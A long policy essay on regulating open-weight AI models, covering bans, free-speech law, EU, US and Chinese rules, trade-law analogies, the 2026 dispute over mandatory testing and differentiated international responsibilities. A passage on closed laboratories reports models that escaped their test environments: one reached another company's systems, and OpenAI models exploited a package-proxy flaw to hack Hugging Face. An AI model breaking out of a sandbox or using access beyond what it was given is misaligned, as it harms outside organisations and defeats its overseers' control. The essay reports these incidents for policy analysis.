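MacCarthy (2026), in *US Government's AI Risk Review Should Apply to Open Weight Models*, argues that even a national ban would be easier to enforce than critics suggest. Most users depend on download platforms and cloud companies that the US government can regulate. A banned model would still circulate illegally, but ordinary businesses would avoid it. Khawam (2026), in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models*, also thinks controls can work after publication if governments apply them at the right chokepoints.

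This is a good reply to the claim that a ban would do nothing, but it does not address Amodei's objection that the attackers are unlikely to be legitimate businesses. A ban would hinder unskilled attackers who depend on well-known websites, and anyone using models that need large rented machines, much more than it would hinder a skilled group with its own computers and a private copy of the model.

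### The free-speech objection in American law

In the United States, a licence to publish weights could also conflict with the First Amendment's protection of free speech. Courts are especially suspicious of prior restraint, which means requiring official permission before publication. If weights count as speech, a court might apply strict scrutiny. The government would then have to show that it had a compelling reason for the restriction and that no less restrictive measure would serve the purpose.

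The legal publication Lawfare has published a strong version of this objection, that language models have a clear claim to count as "pure speech" because they model expressive activity. Lawmakers could still regulate under this view, but they would have to be careful about exactly what they regulated.

Rozenshtein (2024) takes the opposite view in *There Is No General First Amendment Right to Distribute Machine-Learning Model Weights*, arguing that weights mainly function as instructions for machines. A federal appeals court protected source code in *Junger v. Daley* (2000) because programmers use it to exchange ideas, but people can learn very little by reading a list of weights. *Constitutional Law and AI Governance* (2025) likewise concludes that the First Amendment probably protects a model's algorithms but not its weights.

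Lawfare's *AI Safety Laws Are Not (Necessarily) a First Amendment Problem* takes a more moderate position. It argues that ChatGPT's answers are hard to understand as messages from OpenAI, since ChatGPT might name Paul as the best Beatle even if everyone at the company disagrees. But it accepts that some laws on model weights or outputs could still violate the First Amendment.

Rozenshtein's argument seems stronger for weights, since few people publish them to communicate an idea. But the law is unsettled, and the protections Vagle wants in any licensing regime have a precedent in *Freedman v. Maryland* (1965), a Supreme Court case on film licensing. The Court required censors to act quickly, prove that a film was unprotected and go to court to uphold a refusal. For model weights, this could mean a fixed period for testing, after which the regulator would have to approve the release or justify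 a refusal to a judge.

Such a deadline would protect developers from an endless review, but it might expire before testers finished difficult work. A regulator could reduce this problem by starting tests before the developer is ready to publish. The free-speech objection is therefore a stronger argument against broad or open-ended licensing than against restricting a model that tests have shown to be dangerous. An international agreement would not remove the objection, because American treaties are subject to the Constitution.

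### Where openness brings lighter duties

Current and recent rules often place lighter duties on developers of open-weight models than on developers of closed ones, although the residual-risk argument would support stricter limits on dangerous open models.

| Rule | Status | Treatment of open weights |
|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | In force | Less documentation for qualifying models, but no such relief at systemic risk |
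| US diffusion rule | Rescission announced in May 2025 | No export licence for published weights |
| US federal risk review | Began in August 2026, formally voluntary | Apparently outside the review when it began |
| China's revised export list | Draft of October 2026 | Automatic licences for open-sourcing |

The European exemption applies to general-purpose models released under a free and open-source licence. Their developers must publish the weights and information about the model's architecture and use. In return, they do not have to prepare the usual technical documentation for regulators and for companies that build on the model. They still need a copyright policy and a public summary of the training data. Some open-weight models do not qualify because their licences prohibit commercial use.

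The exemption ends when a model poses systemic risk, which the AI Act presumes if training took more than 10²⁵ FLOP. Tse and colleagues explain that above that level, open-weight developers must also evaluate their models, test them adversarially, report serious incidents and maintain cybersecurity protections. These duties have applied since August 2025.

This arrangement fits the residual-risk argument fairly well, because it mainly reduces paperwork for weaker models. But the threshold for systemic risk is the same for open and closed models, so an open model just below it could be more dangerous than a closed model just above it and still have fewer duties. The European Commission can correct such cases by designating a model below the threshold as a systemic risk.

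The US diffusion rule of January 2025 would have required export licences for the weights of some closed models trained with more than 10²⁶ FLOP. It excluded all published weights because the Commerce Department considered their benefits greater than their risks at the time. It also excluded closed models less powerful than the best open one, so every stronger open release could have exempted more closed models. This second exemption made sense as part of keeping secret abilities from foreign rivals, who had no reason to steal a model worse than one they could download, but it did not address the danger of the best open model itself. The Trump administration announced in May 2025 that it would rescind the rule and not enforce it.

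The federal risk review of August 2026 departs more clearly from the residual-risk argument, because it covers the most capable models but apparently exempted open-weight ones when it began. MacCarthy describes the programme as voluntary in name only, since companies that refuse to cooperate could face export controls or other intervention. Reviewers can test an open model without its safeguards, though some people defend the exemption by arguing that reviewing the safeguards would be pointless because users can remove them.

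MacCarthy uses two Meta models to show how odd the exclusion could be. During a cybersecurity test, the closed model Muse Spark 1.1 reached the internet through an outside tester's mistake and altered another company's internal systems. In August, Meta was planning to publish the weights of a newer version, Muse Spark 1.2, which could have avoided the review because Meta intended to give up control of it. MacCarthy also thinks the exclusion wastes bargaining power with China, because the United States could make safety checks a condition of access to its market.

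On 16 October 2026, China's government proposed new export controls that treat openness differently. They cover 40 technologies, including 23 in AI. According to Global Times' *China adds 40 technologies in AI, biomedicine and PV for export controls* (2026), the draft would prohibit exports of the core technology of large models trained on key sensitive national data and of technology for generating malicious code with AI. It would restrict exports of technology that uses AI to find software flaws. AsiaOne's *Beijing seeks tighter grip on AI exports amid US rivalry* (2026) places the proposal in the context of China's competition with Washington.

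Under the draft, a company could still use a restricted model to serve foreign customers through an API, app or website, because this would not count as exporting the model's technology. Deploying the model locally abroad would count, as 谢 and 黄 (2026) explain in *商务部详解修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》*. However, in 凤凰网's *商务部新闻发言人就修订《中国禁止出口限制出口技术目录》答记者问* (2026), the commerce ministry promises automatic licences for open-sourcing AI technology, with approval almost as soon as a company files. Technology that is already public would fall outside the controls.

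Open-weight developers would therefore have slightly more paperwork than API providers. But a company might face closer review for installing a restricted model at one foreign hospital than for publishing the weights to everyone. This difference is hard to justify as protection against misuse, one of the ministry's stated reasons for the controls, and fits better with its other stated aim of supporting open-source development. Automatic licences would presumably not cover technologies on the prohibited list.

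The draft is consistent with the position Webster described in August. *Will China Crack Down on Open-Weight Models?* (Webster, 2026) argued that Beijing wanted both openness and control and had not decided how to balance them. Officials could have stopped the release of Kimi K3, so they evidently did not consider its risk unacceptable, but a greater cyber threat to Chinese interests might change their minds. If it did, the government would already have a licensing system and could begin reviewing applications it had previously approved automatically.

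## Equal treatment of open and closed developers

A regulator that judges models by residual risk may let one company sell API access to a model but forbid another to publish the weights of an equally capable model. The second company could reasonably ask whether this is discrimination. Equal treatment requires a government to treat like cases alike and to have a relevant reason for treating cases differently. But people who appeal to this principle may disagree about whether a rule should have the same wording for all developers, tolerate the same risk from them or impose the same burden on them.

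### Three kinds of equality

Formal equality means that a rule with the same wording applies to all developers. Equality of standard means that society tolerates the same risk from each developer, even if developers have to meet different conditions to stay within it. Equality of effect means that the rule burdens all developers about equally.

These ideas conflict when only some developers can obey a rule. For example, requiring developers to be able to withdraw any model within a day of an official order amounts to a ban on publishing weights.

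| Kind of equality | What has to be the same | Verdict on the withdrawal rule |
|---|---|---|
| Formal equality | The wording of the rule | Fair, because it applies to everyone |
| Equality of standard | The tolerated risk | Fair only for models that are too dangerous to release without a means of withdrawal |
| Equality of effect | The size of the burden | Unfair, because API providers must prepare to switch off a service while the others must stop publishing |

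Formal equality is too easy to satisfy, because a legislature can apply the same rule to everyone and still ban almost anything by requiring something that only one group can do. Anatole France mocked this kind of fairness in an 1894 novel, in which a character praises the law for forbidding rich and poor alike to sleep under bridges.

Equality of effect has the opposite problem. Any safety rule places a heavier burden on makers of more dangerous products. A braking standard, for example, burdens a manufacturer more if its cars brake poorly. To equalize burdens, a government would have to be lenient with dangerous products or impose pointless duties on safe ones. A very unequal burden is still a good reason to examine a rule closely, because it may mean that the rule does something other than reduce risk.

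The withdrawal rule also fails under equality of standard, at least if it covers every model. In the earlier example, society tolerated a residual risk of 1, API safeguards removed 90% of the risk and built-in safeguards removed 20%. The rule would forbid an open-weight model with a hazard of 0.5, though its residual risk would be only 0.4, and allow an API model with a hazard of 15, though its residual risk would be 1.5. A regulator could avoid both mistakes by stating the tolerated risk and letting each developer show how its model will stay below that level.

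### Two cases from trade law

International trade law has dealt with a similar problem for decades. Members of the World Trade Organization (WTO) promise not to treat imported products less favourably than "like" domestic ones, but they may protect public health. WTO judges have had to decide when a danger makes two competing products different, and when a rule that looks neutral is unfair.

In *EC–Asbestos* (2001), Canada, which exported chrysotile asbestos, challenged a French ban on asbestos. Chrysotile competed with fibres of glass, cellulose and a plastic called PVA in products such as cement sheets. The panel that first heard the case left health out of its comparison, found that the fibres were alike, and then upheld the ban under a separate exception for health measures. The Appellate Body also upheld the ban but rejected the panel's comparison. It considered four kinds of evidence: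 physical properties, uses, consumers' preferences and customs classification. It treated the cancer risk as a physical property that would also affect demand, since a manufacturer might have to compensate people who fell ill. It concluded that Canada had not shown that the fibres were alike. One of the three members who heard the appeal thought the evidence of cancer was enough to find that the fibres were not alike, however closely they competed.

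This disagreement affected who had to prove what. Under the panel's approach, Canada only had to show that the products competed, and France then had to justify the ban. Under the Appellate Body's approach, Canada had to show that the products were alike despite the cancer risk.

Canada also proposed a milder alternative, "controlled use", which meant handling asbestos under strict safety procedures. The Appellate Body held that France did not have to accept this. The panel had doubted that the procedures would work for builders and people repairing their own homes, who were among the main users and were hard to supervise. Downloaded weights resemble asbestos in private homes because their use is hard to supervise, whereas API deployment is closer to controlled use in a factory.

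*US–Clove Cigarettes* (2012) concerned a 2009 American law that banned flavoured cigarettes to discourage young people from smoking. The ban covered clove, fruit and sweet flavours but exempted menthol. The law did not mention any country, but most clove cigarettes came from Indonesia, and American companies made nearly all the menthol ones.

The Appellate Body found that the law harmed the competitive position of the imported cigarettes, and that this harm did not come exclusively from a legitimate regulatory distinction. The other flavours were banned because they hide the harshness of tobacco, and menthol does this too. The United States replied that a menthol ban could burden the health system with millions of smokers in withdrawal and create a black market. The judges doubted this, because those smokers were addicted to nicotine and could still buy ordinary cigarettes. They objected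 only to the exemption for menthol cigarettes, a similar domestic product, and not to banning clove cigarettes for health reasons.

### Applying the tests to AI models

Under the *Asbestos* approach, whether open and closed releases are alike depends on the model. For a model with ordinary abilities, the downloaded and hosted versions do much the same work, and many customers choose between them on price. Neither adds much danger, so a stricter rule for the download would be hard to justify. But if a model can break into well-defended networks, people can easily remove the download's safeguards in private, and that is a relevant difference, much as the cancer risk was for asbestos.

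Judging by customers' preferences, open and closed models compete for some work but not all of it. The law firm Mishcon de Reya uses both, as it explains in *Examining Anthropic's proposals for regulating open AI models* (2026). It finds closed models often better for general analysis and drafting, and open weights better when data must stay on the premises or a court may need an audit trail.

The *Clove Cigarettes* test is more useful for judging particular rules, because it asks whether the danger explains the whole of the extra burden.

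| Rule | Who bears an extra burden | Does the danger explain all of it? |
|---|---|---|
| Every model must be withdrawable within a day | All open-weight developers | No, because the rule also stops harmless releases |
| Only API models may exceed a danger threshold, and nobody checks their safeguards | Developers of capable open models | No, because careless API providers escape it |
| One tolerated risk, judged by the safeguards that will still work | Developers of dangerous open models | Yes, if the tests are sound |
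| A ban on Chinese open-weight models only | Chinese developers and their users | No, because equally capable American weights remain legal |

When an API provider keeps no logs and ignores abuse, nobody can stop misuse of its model. The same problem justified the restriction on open weights, but the rule exempts the provider, just as the US ban on flavored cigarettes exempted menthol. Equal treatment therefore requires inspecting API providers as well as testing open-weight models.

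The analogy is limited because WTO rules protect products according to where they come from, which a manufacturer usually can't change, whereas Moonshot could keep a model behind its API. An open-weight developer's complaint is therefore weaker than Indonesia's complaint about its cigarettes, but it still has some force because customers may want the model specifically for the freedom that the weights give them.

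Demand is also a poorer guide to the danger of AI models than to that of asbestos. A company that buys asbestos may have to pay for the illnesses it causes, but a company that downloads a model rarely suffers when a stranger misuses another copy. People who are not competitors, such as researchers who want to examine a model, also count for little in the trade tests.

The evidence of danger is also weaker for open-weight models than it was for asbestos. Doctors had linked asbestos to cancer for decades before the French ban, whereas most of the evidence about dangerous open-weight models is months old and still disputed. That is a reason to follow the panel's order of proof for any lasting restriction, so that the government has to show that a model is dangerous and the developer doesn't have to prove it harmless.

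### The dispute of July to November 2026

The American dispute was at first about prohibition but soon became about tests. The open letter of 24 July first appeared with 25 signatories, including chipmakers, server vendors, cloud operators and venture funds, according to Tom's Hardware's *Nvidia and 24 other companies sign open weights letter*. The technology blog Techdirt (2026) credits Nvidia with organising it. OpenAI and Google joined within days, after their absence attracted attention. OpenAI's signature was a surprise because Axios' *OpenAI and Anthropic unite against open models* (2026) had placed it on the other side two days before the letter came out. More than 270 organisations had signed by 3 August.

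The letter, as Microsoft published it, concedes that open weights carry "real and distinct risks", because the original developer loses control and modified versions are hard to trace. But it opposes a ban, arguing that defenders need models as good as the attackers' and that relying on a few closed models creates single points of failure. It calls for protections based on demonstrated harms and takes no position on mandatory testing.

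Anthropic replied on 27 July with the statement in which Amodei rejected a ban and called for mandatory tests of all sufficiently capable models. It described open-weight models without dangerous abilities as a public good and agreed that they strengthen competition, at least for some uses. Amodei disagreed that wide access necessarily helps defenders more than attackers, because a capable model might help someone turn a virus into a weapon quickly, while preparing a defence would take years. He thought tests should settle such questions before release and would have to be global to be effective, so China would need to take part.

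Both sides therefore opposed a ban on open-weight models as a category, but they disagreed about when the government should act. The signatories wanted it to respond to demonstrated harms, while Anthropic wanted it to look for dangers before anyone could download a model.

The software developer Xe Iaso answered in *Anthropic posted cringe on main* (2026) that mandatory testing would be "functionally a ban" and complained that Anthropic had hardly explained what it would involve. David Sacks, an investor who has advised President Trump on AI, made a similar argument on a podcast in August, according to Benzinga's *David Sacks Calls AI Regulation a 'Trojan Horse'* (2026). Sacks expected voluntary standards to become law, after which regulators might demand the same safeguards from open and closed models. He argued that open models could then be "shut off" because nobody can monitor or withdraw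 them.

The US government's voluntary review of new models at first left out American open-weight ones, but by mid-August officials were preparing to include those that reached the frontier, according to PYMNTS's *White House AI Testing Shift Could Put Open Models in Risk File* (2026). Amodei welcomed the reported change. But Conner (2026), in *The Many Open Questions About the Trump Administration's New De Facto AI...*, pointed out in October that the government had still not published the framework and that nobody outside the government could be sure which models it covered.

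Anthropic then made the argument in California, telling Governor Gavin Newsom in late October that the state should be able to ask a court to block models that pose a serious risk (Stanciuc, 2026, *Anthropic tells Governor Gavin Newsom courts should be able to block risky AI models*). In November, Z.ai, an open-weight developer, and Concordia AI supported stricter treatment of open models by recommending a lower danger threshold for them than for closed ones.

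### Whether the same tests would end capable open releases

The critics' prediction depends partly on what "the same tests" means. Regulators could demand the same safeguards from everyone, including logs and a way to withdraw the model. Every open-weight model would then fail, as Sacks fears. Regulators could instead ignore safeguards and apply one limit to each model's raw abilities. That would not disadvantage open-weight developers, but it would keep some closed models off the market even though their providers could have controlled them. Or regulators could measure the danger each model will pose in the form people will get, by testing an API model with its filters and account checks, and an open-weight model after a serious attempt to remove its refusals.

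Anthropic's statementproposes tests of cyber, biological and alignment risks, not a particular list of safeguards. Sacks's objection is therefore more a warning about how officials might carry out the proposal than a refutation of it. The warning is still useful, because officials can enforce a checklist more easily than a judgement about risk.

The effect on open releases also depends on what happens after a bad result. The Institute for Security and Technology's *Democratic Governance of Frontier AI* (2026) discusses a proposal under which a federal centre would have to evaluate models before release but could not block them. If the centre missed its deadline, the developer could go ahead. A bad result might still frighten a developer's lawyers or customers. The institute adds that the requirement would be effective only if the centre had enough staff and equipment to keep up with new models.

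Anthropic wants tests with stronger consequences. In June, Amodei called for mandatory testing and government power to block dangerous models, according to Axios' *Anthropic CEO says government should block dangerous AI* (2026). The October proposal to Newsom would leave the decision to a court. This would protect developers more than letting an official order a block, but the court could still stop a release.

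Iaso could probably keep using open weights. It runs a version of a Qwen model with 35 billion weights at home, mainly to operate simple tools and summarise chat messages. Anthropic supports exempting less capable models, so a model this small would not need a test. The objection is much stronger for models like GLM-5.3 and Kimi K3.1 Pro. If testers removed their refusals and then applied a strict limit on hacking ability, they might well recommend against publication. The same would happen to more open models as abilities increased, unless defences or built-in safeguards also improved. Anthropic mentions research with AE Studio on "modular training strategies" that might make open-weight models safer, but doesn't claim to have solved the problem.

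The critics may therefore be right that effective tests would end open releases at the frontier for a time. This would be a serious loss, but it wouldn't by itself show unequal treatment, since a safety test is supposed to stop dangerous products more often than safe ones. The tests would be unfair to open-weight developers if they were less demanding for closed models, for example because testers accepted a provider's description of its filters without checking it or ignored the chance that someone would steal the weights.

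### Commercial interests and who writes the rules

Closed laboratories would gain from stricter rules for open weights, because free models that are almost as good as paid ones take customers from them. Anthropic has admitted that a ban on Chinese open-weight models would protect American AI companies from competition. David Sacks accuses Anthropic's Dario Amodei of "regulatory capture", in which a company or industry gets the government to write rules that serve its interests. *David Sacks says Anthropic's Dario Amodei wants a 'DMV for AI.'* (Kahn, 2026) reports that Sacks also predicts a regulator would create long queues of models waiting for approval, like the queues at American vehicle licensing offices (DMVs).

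Supporters of open weights have commercial interests too. Axios' *Big Tech lines up in support of open-weight AI* (2026) points out that Nvidia benefits from every additional model that needs its chips. Cloud companies can rent out machines to people who run downloaded models, and investors own shares in start-ups that would otherwise have to pay for API access.

None of this determines whether the argument for stricter limits is correct. People can remove GLM-5.3's refusals whether or not Anthropic profits from saying so, and Irregular's tests gave evidence of the problem that did not come from Anthropic. Z.ai's support for a lower threshold is also harder to explain by self-interest, because a lower threshold could restrict the company's own releases.

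Commercial interest matters more where outsiders must rely on a company's word. In the residual-risk example, an API provider whose safeguards remove 90% of the risk is allowed to offer a model five times as hazardous as one whose safeguards remove 50%. A closed laboratory can therefore raise the limit on its own models, and keep its advantage over open competitors, by exaggerating its safeguards. An open-weight developer has a similar reason to make only a weak attempt to remove its model's refusals when it tests the model and reports the results. Neither developer should supply the figure that decides how its own model is regulated.

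Critics can also judge each of a company's proposals separately. Techdirt acknowledges that Anthropic's tests would cover Claude, but sees no safety reason for the company's proposed crackdown on distillation, because tests would catch a dangerous ability however the model acquired it. Anthropic mainly defends the crackdown as a way to keep authoritarian governments from catching up with the United States. Mishcon de Reya makes a related criticism of this focus on China, which may be right as American policy but is not a safety argument. Techdirt goes slightly too far, because if distillation helps open-weight models catch up sooner, it gives defenders less time to prepare. Tests would not restore that time unless they led to a delay.

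The charge of capture is most persuasive as an argument about who should write the rules. In July the Trump administration was considering an independent regulator, patterned on FINRA, the private body that supervises American stockbrokers, that would vet AI models with industry input, according to Claims Journal's *US Considers Creating Finra-Like Watchdog to Vet Top AI Models* (2026). Amodei supports a similar idea from Demis Hassabis, the head of Google DeepMind, while Sacks calls it a Trojan horse.

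If closed laboratories dominated such a body, they could turn their own practices into requirements without intending to harm competitors. Engineers who have always relied on logs and account bans will naturally regard a model without them as unsafe. In 2025, AI Frontiers already complained that the emerging standards for responsible development came mainly from closed-source practice.

Mishcon de Reya agrees with Anthropic's proposed structure of tests for capable models and exemptions for smaller developers, but thinks laboratories should not set the thresholds alone. It would be better for the government to decide how much risk to tolerate and for a technical body to write tests that measure it. Open-weight developers, hosting companies and independent security researchers would need seats on that body alongside closed laboratories. The body should publish its methods, except for details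 that would help attackers. Under an unpublished framework like the one Conner describes, companies cannot compare their treatment with their competitors', and nobody outside the government can check whether an exemption is justified.

### Heavier duties for closed frontier laboratories

Closed laboratories could make the opposite complaint, that a rule based on risk would burden them more. They have the most capable models and often use them internally for months before anyone else can. Some of the danger therefore exists before any release, and rules that apply only to published weights would not cover it.

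Kahn reports that in the summer of 2026, for example, OpenAI paused parts of its training for two weeks after its models hacked Hugging Face, and kept some of its largest training runs on hold while it introduced new controls. The company also disclosed that its unreleased Astra model, which had not taken part in the attack, posed "critical" cybersecurity risks under its own safety framework. Nobody outside OpenAI could download Astra or buy access to it, but a mistake in testing or a theft could still have caused great harm.

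According to Mishcon de Reya's account of the attack, OpenAI had made the models less likely to refuse requests so that it could measure their hacking ability. The models found a flaw in the package proxy, a server that supplies software to the test environment, and used it to reach the internet. OpenAI did not identify the problem for about ten days. Hugging Face detected and contained the intrusion, and had reported it to the police before anyone knew which models were responsible.

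A risk-based rule would therefore require laboratories with very capable models to isolate their tests properly, protect the weights from theft, monitor how their own staff and agents use the models, and report serious incidents. It might also require outside evaluation before internal use. The June proposal that Axios described includes tests for loss of control and for a model's ability to automate AI research, dangers that could appear inside the company long before a customer uses the model.

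Closed laboratories might object that they would have heavy duties for models the public cannot use, while a competitor could publish a slightly weaker model without those duties. A reasonable answer is that the same standard would apply to both. The duties would depend on what a model can do and who has access to it, so an open-weight developer with an equally capable unreleased model would have the same duties until it published the weights. It would also face a further test before publishing them, and the closed laboratory would have to keep securing and monitoring its model for as long as it held it.

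It is hard to say which developer would bear the larger burden. An API provider may spend years paying for logs, security staff and investigations. An open-weight developer avoids most of these expenses after release but may be barred from releasing its model at all. This is another reason not to aim for equality of effect, since regulators would have to compare a steady expense with the loss of an entire way of doing business.

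A provider with good logs will discover and report misuse that an open-weight developer never learns of. Penalising companies by the number of incidents they report would therefore punish those that keep the best records. The regulator should instead penalise concealment and slow responses, and treat a lack of reports about an open-weight model as missing information.

Amodei presents this unequal burden as an answer to the charge of regulatory capture. In a post on X in August, he wrote that Anthropic tries to propose rules that slow frontier companies and help smaller competitors. For example, it favours stricter tests for models at the frontier than for those behind it. It also wants any agreement to slow AI development to apply to the best models while others catch up.

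This would help challengers, but it would make a developer's duties depend on how far its model is behind the leading one. A closed model some way behind the frontier may need only light testing because its provider can still control it. Releasing the weights of an equally capable model might create more risk than is tolerated, even though stronger closed models exist. If every challenger behind the leader could release its weights, open models would reach dangerous abilities a few months after closed ones did. A fixed limit on risk would avoid this but help challengers less.

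### What compliance costs small developers

Large companies can usually comply with regulation more cheaply than small ones. If a full set of safety tests costs $2 million, it adds 0.2% to the cost of a $1 billion training run but 20% to the cost of a $10 million one. Delay can be worse than the cost of testing, because a start-up with enough money for a year would spend a quarter of it while waiting three months for approval.

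Techdirt warns that mandatory testing could become an expensive box-checking exercise that only the largest companies can afford. Kahn accepts that compliance has economies of scale, but doubts that regulation has to destroy competition, and notes that San Francisco has more than 3,000 restaurants despite its food safety rules. The comparison shows that many small businesses can survive inspections, but it is less reassuring for frontier AI, which has so few developers that losing two or three would matter.

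Anthropic's answer is to exempt small companies. Amodei gives the example of SB 53, a Californian law on frontier AI with a revenue threshold of $500 million. The exemption is narrower than Amodei suggests, because a smaller company that trains a model with more than 10²⁶ FLOP still has to publish some safety information and report serious incidents. An exemption based on revenue also fits badly with a single standard of risk, because people can misuse the weights of a dangerous model just as easily when the company that published them has little revenue.

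It makes more sense to exempt models based on their abilities and to help small companies pay for the tests they need. A cheap screening test would spare most of these companies further expense. For the rest, a public institute could run the full tests for free, funded by a levy on the largest developers. The institute would also often test more effectively, since a small team may lack the experts or computing power to attack its own model as thoroughly as OpenAI attacked gpt-oss.

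Many small companies adapt other developers' models instead of training their own from scratch. When US officials were considering a ban, Harry Godfrey of the Little Tech Association, which represents nearly 200 Silicon Valley companies, called it an "existential threat" to hundreds of businesses that use open-source models, according to *Anthropic Never Advocated For Ban on Open-Weights Models* (2026). Godfrey was objecting to a ban, not to tests, but a badly written testing rule could have a similar effect. People have published well over a hundred thousand versions of Qwen alone. If every fine-tuned version counted as a new release, testers would be overwhelmed and most small developers would give up. The rule should cover only versions that add substantial dangerous abilities or let people do more than they already could with the original after removing its safeguards.

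Exemptions can create a sudden jump in obligations, which AI Frontiers calls a "regulatory cliff". An open-weight developer just below a threshold may have almost no duties, while one just above it faces uncertain liability for what strangers do with its model. Regulators can make the increase more gradual by requiring documentation first, then screening, and finally full tests. They could also promise that a developer who passes the tests and reports the results honestly won't be liable merely because someone later misuses the weights. Even AI Frontiers, which supports making powerful open models legal by default, would accept independent evaluation and a documented release decision if these proved necessary.

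### The advantage of releasing before the rule

A new rule would also favour developers that had already published their weights. Alibaba and Meta would keep the developers and businesses that have built on Qwen and Llama, while a newcomer might be unable to publish a similar model. The United States defended its similar exemption for menthol cigarettes by pointing to the large number of people who already smoked them. That argument is stronger for weights, because governments could have removed menthol cigarettes from shops but cannot recall a model from private computers.

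However, this only justifies leaving the existing copies alone. It doesn't justify letting Alibaba or Meta publish more dangerous successors under the old rules, or stopping a newcomer from publishing a model no more dangerous than theirs. If the regulator compared every new release with the models public on a fixed date, newcomers could publish anything that added no significant danger to what was available then. They would still have to win users from better-known models, but the law would not add to that disadvantage.

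Restrictions would be most unfair if they punished developers for being careful. Suppose two companies finish equally capable models a month before a rule takes effect. One publishes its model immediately, and the other spends the month testing. If the rule forbids the second release, the careful company loses its investment and the hasty one has no competitor. Because the first model is already public, the second would probably add little danger, and a regulator that judged both by the same standard would have good reason to approve it. If the tests found that both models were too dangerous, the regulator should still refuse any release that would add to the danger. It could then compensate the careful company for part of its testing costs, so that the next developer has less reason to rush.

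## Common but differentiated responsibilities applied to AI

An international agreement that kept the most capable models behind APIs could burden states very unequally, even if it treated all developers the same. The United States and China would have to restrain their own companies, while countries without such companies would lose models they had hoped to download. In environmental negotiations, developing countries use the principle of common but differentiated responsibilities (CBDR) to argue that they owe less than rich countries do. Some governments and campaigners now want to apply it to digital technology, including AI. Whether CBDR supports lighter rules on releasing weights depends on why states' responsibilities differ and how a release in one country affects the others.

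### The principle in environmental treaties

The principle first appeared in the Rio Declaration of 1992, which is not legally binding. Under Principle 7, states have different responsibilities because they have contributed differently to the degradation of the global environment. Developed countries acknowledge a particular responsibility because of the pressure their societies put on the environment and because of the technology and money they have.

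Governments negotiated the UN climate convention at the same time, but worded it more cautiously because it would bind them. Under Article 3, they should protect the climate in line with their common but differentiated responsibilities "and respective capabilities", and developed countries should therefore take the lead. The article does not mention that those countries had contributed more to the problem.

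The 2015 Paris Agreement added the words "in the light of different national circumstances". *Untangling the Gordian knot* (Rajamani, 2026) explains that governments could accept this phrase because it was ambiguous. China and India could argue that it changed nothing, while the United States could argue that a country's duties would grow with its economy.

Governments have also put the principle into practice in different ways. The 1997 Kyoto Protocol set binding emission targets only for a list of developed countries. Under the Paris Agreement, every country chooses its own target and explains why it considers the target fair. A review every five years examines collective progress but not whether any particular country has done its share. According to Rajamani, states adopted this system partly because they could not agree on how to divide the burden.

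### What the International Court of Justice decided

In July 2025, the International Court of Justice, the UN's main court, gave an advisory opinion on what states must do about climate change. Rajamani, who was external counsel for Vanuatu in the case, finds that the Court resolved a long dispute about the basis of CBDR but left its legal status open.

The Court held that the principle reflects a need to share burdens equitably. Relevant considerations include each state's historical and current contributions to cumulative emissions, its present capabilities and its national circumstances. For decades, some developed countries had resisted any reference to historical responsibility. The Court cited figures showing that developed countries produced 57% of the carbon dioxide from fossil fuels and industry between 1850 and 2019, while the least developed countries produced 0.4%.

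The Court was much vaguer about the principle's legal status. It described CBDR as a guide to interpreting other rules and held that it creates no new obligations. Judge Xue considered the principle directly applicable as law, and Vice-President Sebutinde thought it should have led to additional obligations for developed countries. But Judges Bhandari and Cleveland warned that it was not a "get-out-of-jail card".

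The Court extended the principle beyond the climate treaties, but only to environmental law. A government therefore could not rely on the opinion to escape a rule about model weights. It would have to persuade the other parties to write CBDR into an AI agreement and specify which duties would differ. The opinion is still useful in that negotiation because it identifies the reasons for differentiation that states are likely to invoke.

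### How the principle entered digital policy

The idea of applying CBDR to AI dates back to at least late 2021, when the Montreal AI Ethics Institute summarised a paper that proposed reviving the principle for AI and climate policy. The proposal came out of a debate about AI's environmental impact, including its carbon footprint.

Governments argued about the principle more directly in December 2025, when the UN General Assembly finished its twenty-year review of the World Summit on the Information Society (WSIS). Digital Watch's *Afternoon session* (2025) transcribes the meeting. Iraq, speaking for the Group of 77 and China (G77), a large bloc of developing countries, regretted that the final document did not mention CBDR, arguing that the omission ignored structural differences in countries' resources and capacities. India called the omission a "dangerous precedent" and promised to oppose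 it in future negotiations. Both still joined the consensus.

India also complained that the document recognised the need for finance and technology transfer but left most commitments to later assessments. The UN Secretariat estimated that the document's new tasks would cost about $1.4 million, largely for a department that would need six more staff. The United States, by contrast, did not want international organisations to set standards for governing the internet, and it opposed references to the UN's new scientific panel on AI.

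The campaign for CBDR continued in July 2026, around the first UN Global Dialogue on AI Governance in Geneva. Two civil society coalitions, the Global Digital Justice Forum and the Global South Alliance, issued a joint statement, published by the African digital policy organisation CIPESA (2026). The coalitions have 45 and 26 member organisations respectively, according to CADE. They argued that international rules on trade, tax and intellectual property transfer wealth from poor countries to rich ones, leaving poor countries unable to build their own digital infrastructure. They called for the world to pay, under CBDR, for locally led AI infrastructure and models in the South.

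Two days after the dialogue, the Forum held a session at the annual WSIS Forum on how to put the principle into practice. The session description, Global Digital Justice Forum's *Common But Differentiated Responsibilities* (2026), acknowledges that CBDR may be only an analogy in digital policy for now. It asks what the principle would mean there and whether governments could begin with a few specific issues.

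### What developing countries have asked for

The G77's requests are mainly about capacity. In August 2025, the G77's *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2025) described capacity-building as the group's top priority in the negotiations over the scientific panel and the Global Dialogue. At the Dialogue, the G77 asked for voluntary financing, technology transfer and support for universities and regulators in a statement with the same title (2026). Neither statement mentioned CBDR.

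The G77 came closest to addressing open weights in May 2026. In a further *Statement on Behalf of the Group of 77 and China* (2026), it called for better access to foundational models and asked governments to examine carefully any measures that restrict flows of technology. The South Centre, an intergovernmental policy institute for developing countries, was more explicit in its *Statement to the First Global Dialogue on Artificial Intelligence Governance* (2026). It wants governments to promote open-source AI because people can adapt it to local languages and avoid dependence on one supplier. It also supports a proposed Global Fund on AI.

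However, none of these organisations asked for developing countries to be allowed to publish weights that other countries must keep private. The two civil society coalitions wanted developers to follow the precautionary principle and called for a worldwide moratorium on some AI systems that threaten human rights, such as remote biometric recognition. They also saw access to weights as only part of the problem, because people who use open-source models often still depend on a few companies for hosting and distribution.

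Other proposals differentiate between models instead of countries. *The Annual AI Governance Report 2025* (2025), from the ITU, the UN's telecommunications agency, mentions calls to restrict capabilities above certain thresholds while keeping smaller models fully open. This would preserve many of the uses that the South Centre values without giving any state a special right to publish dangerous models.

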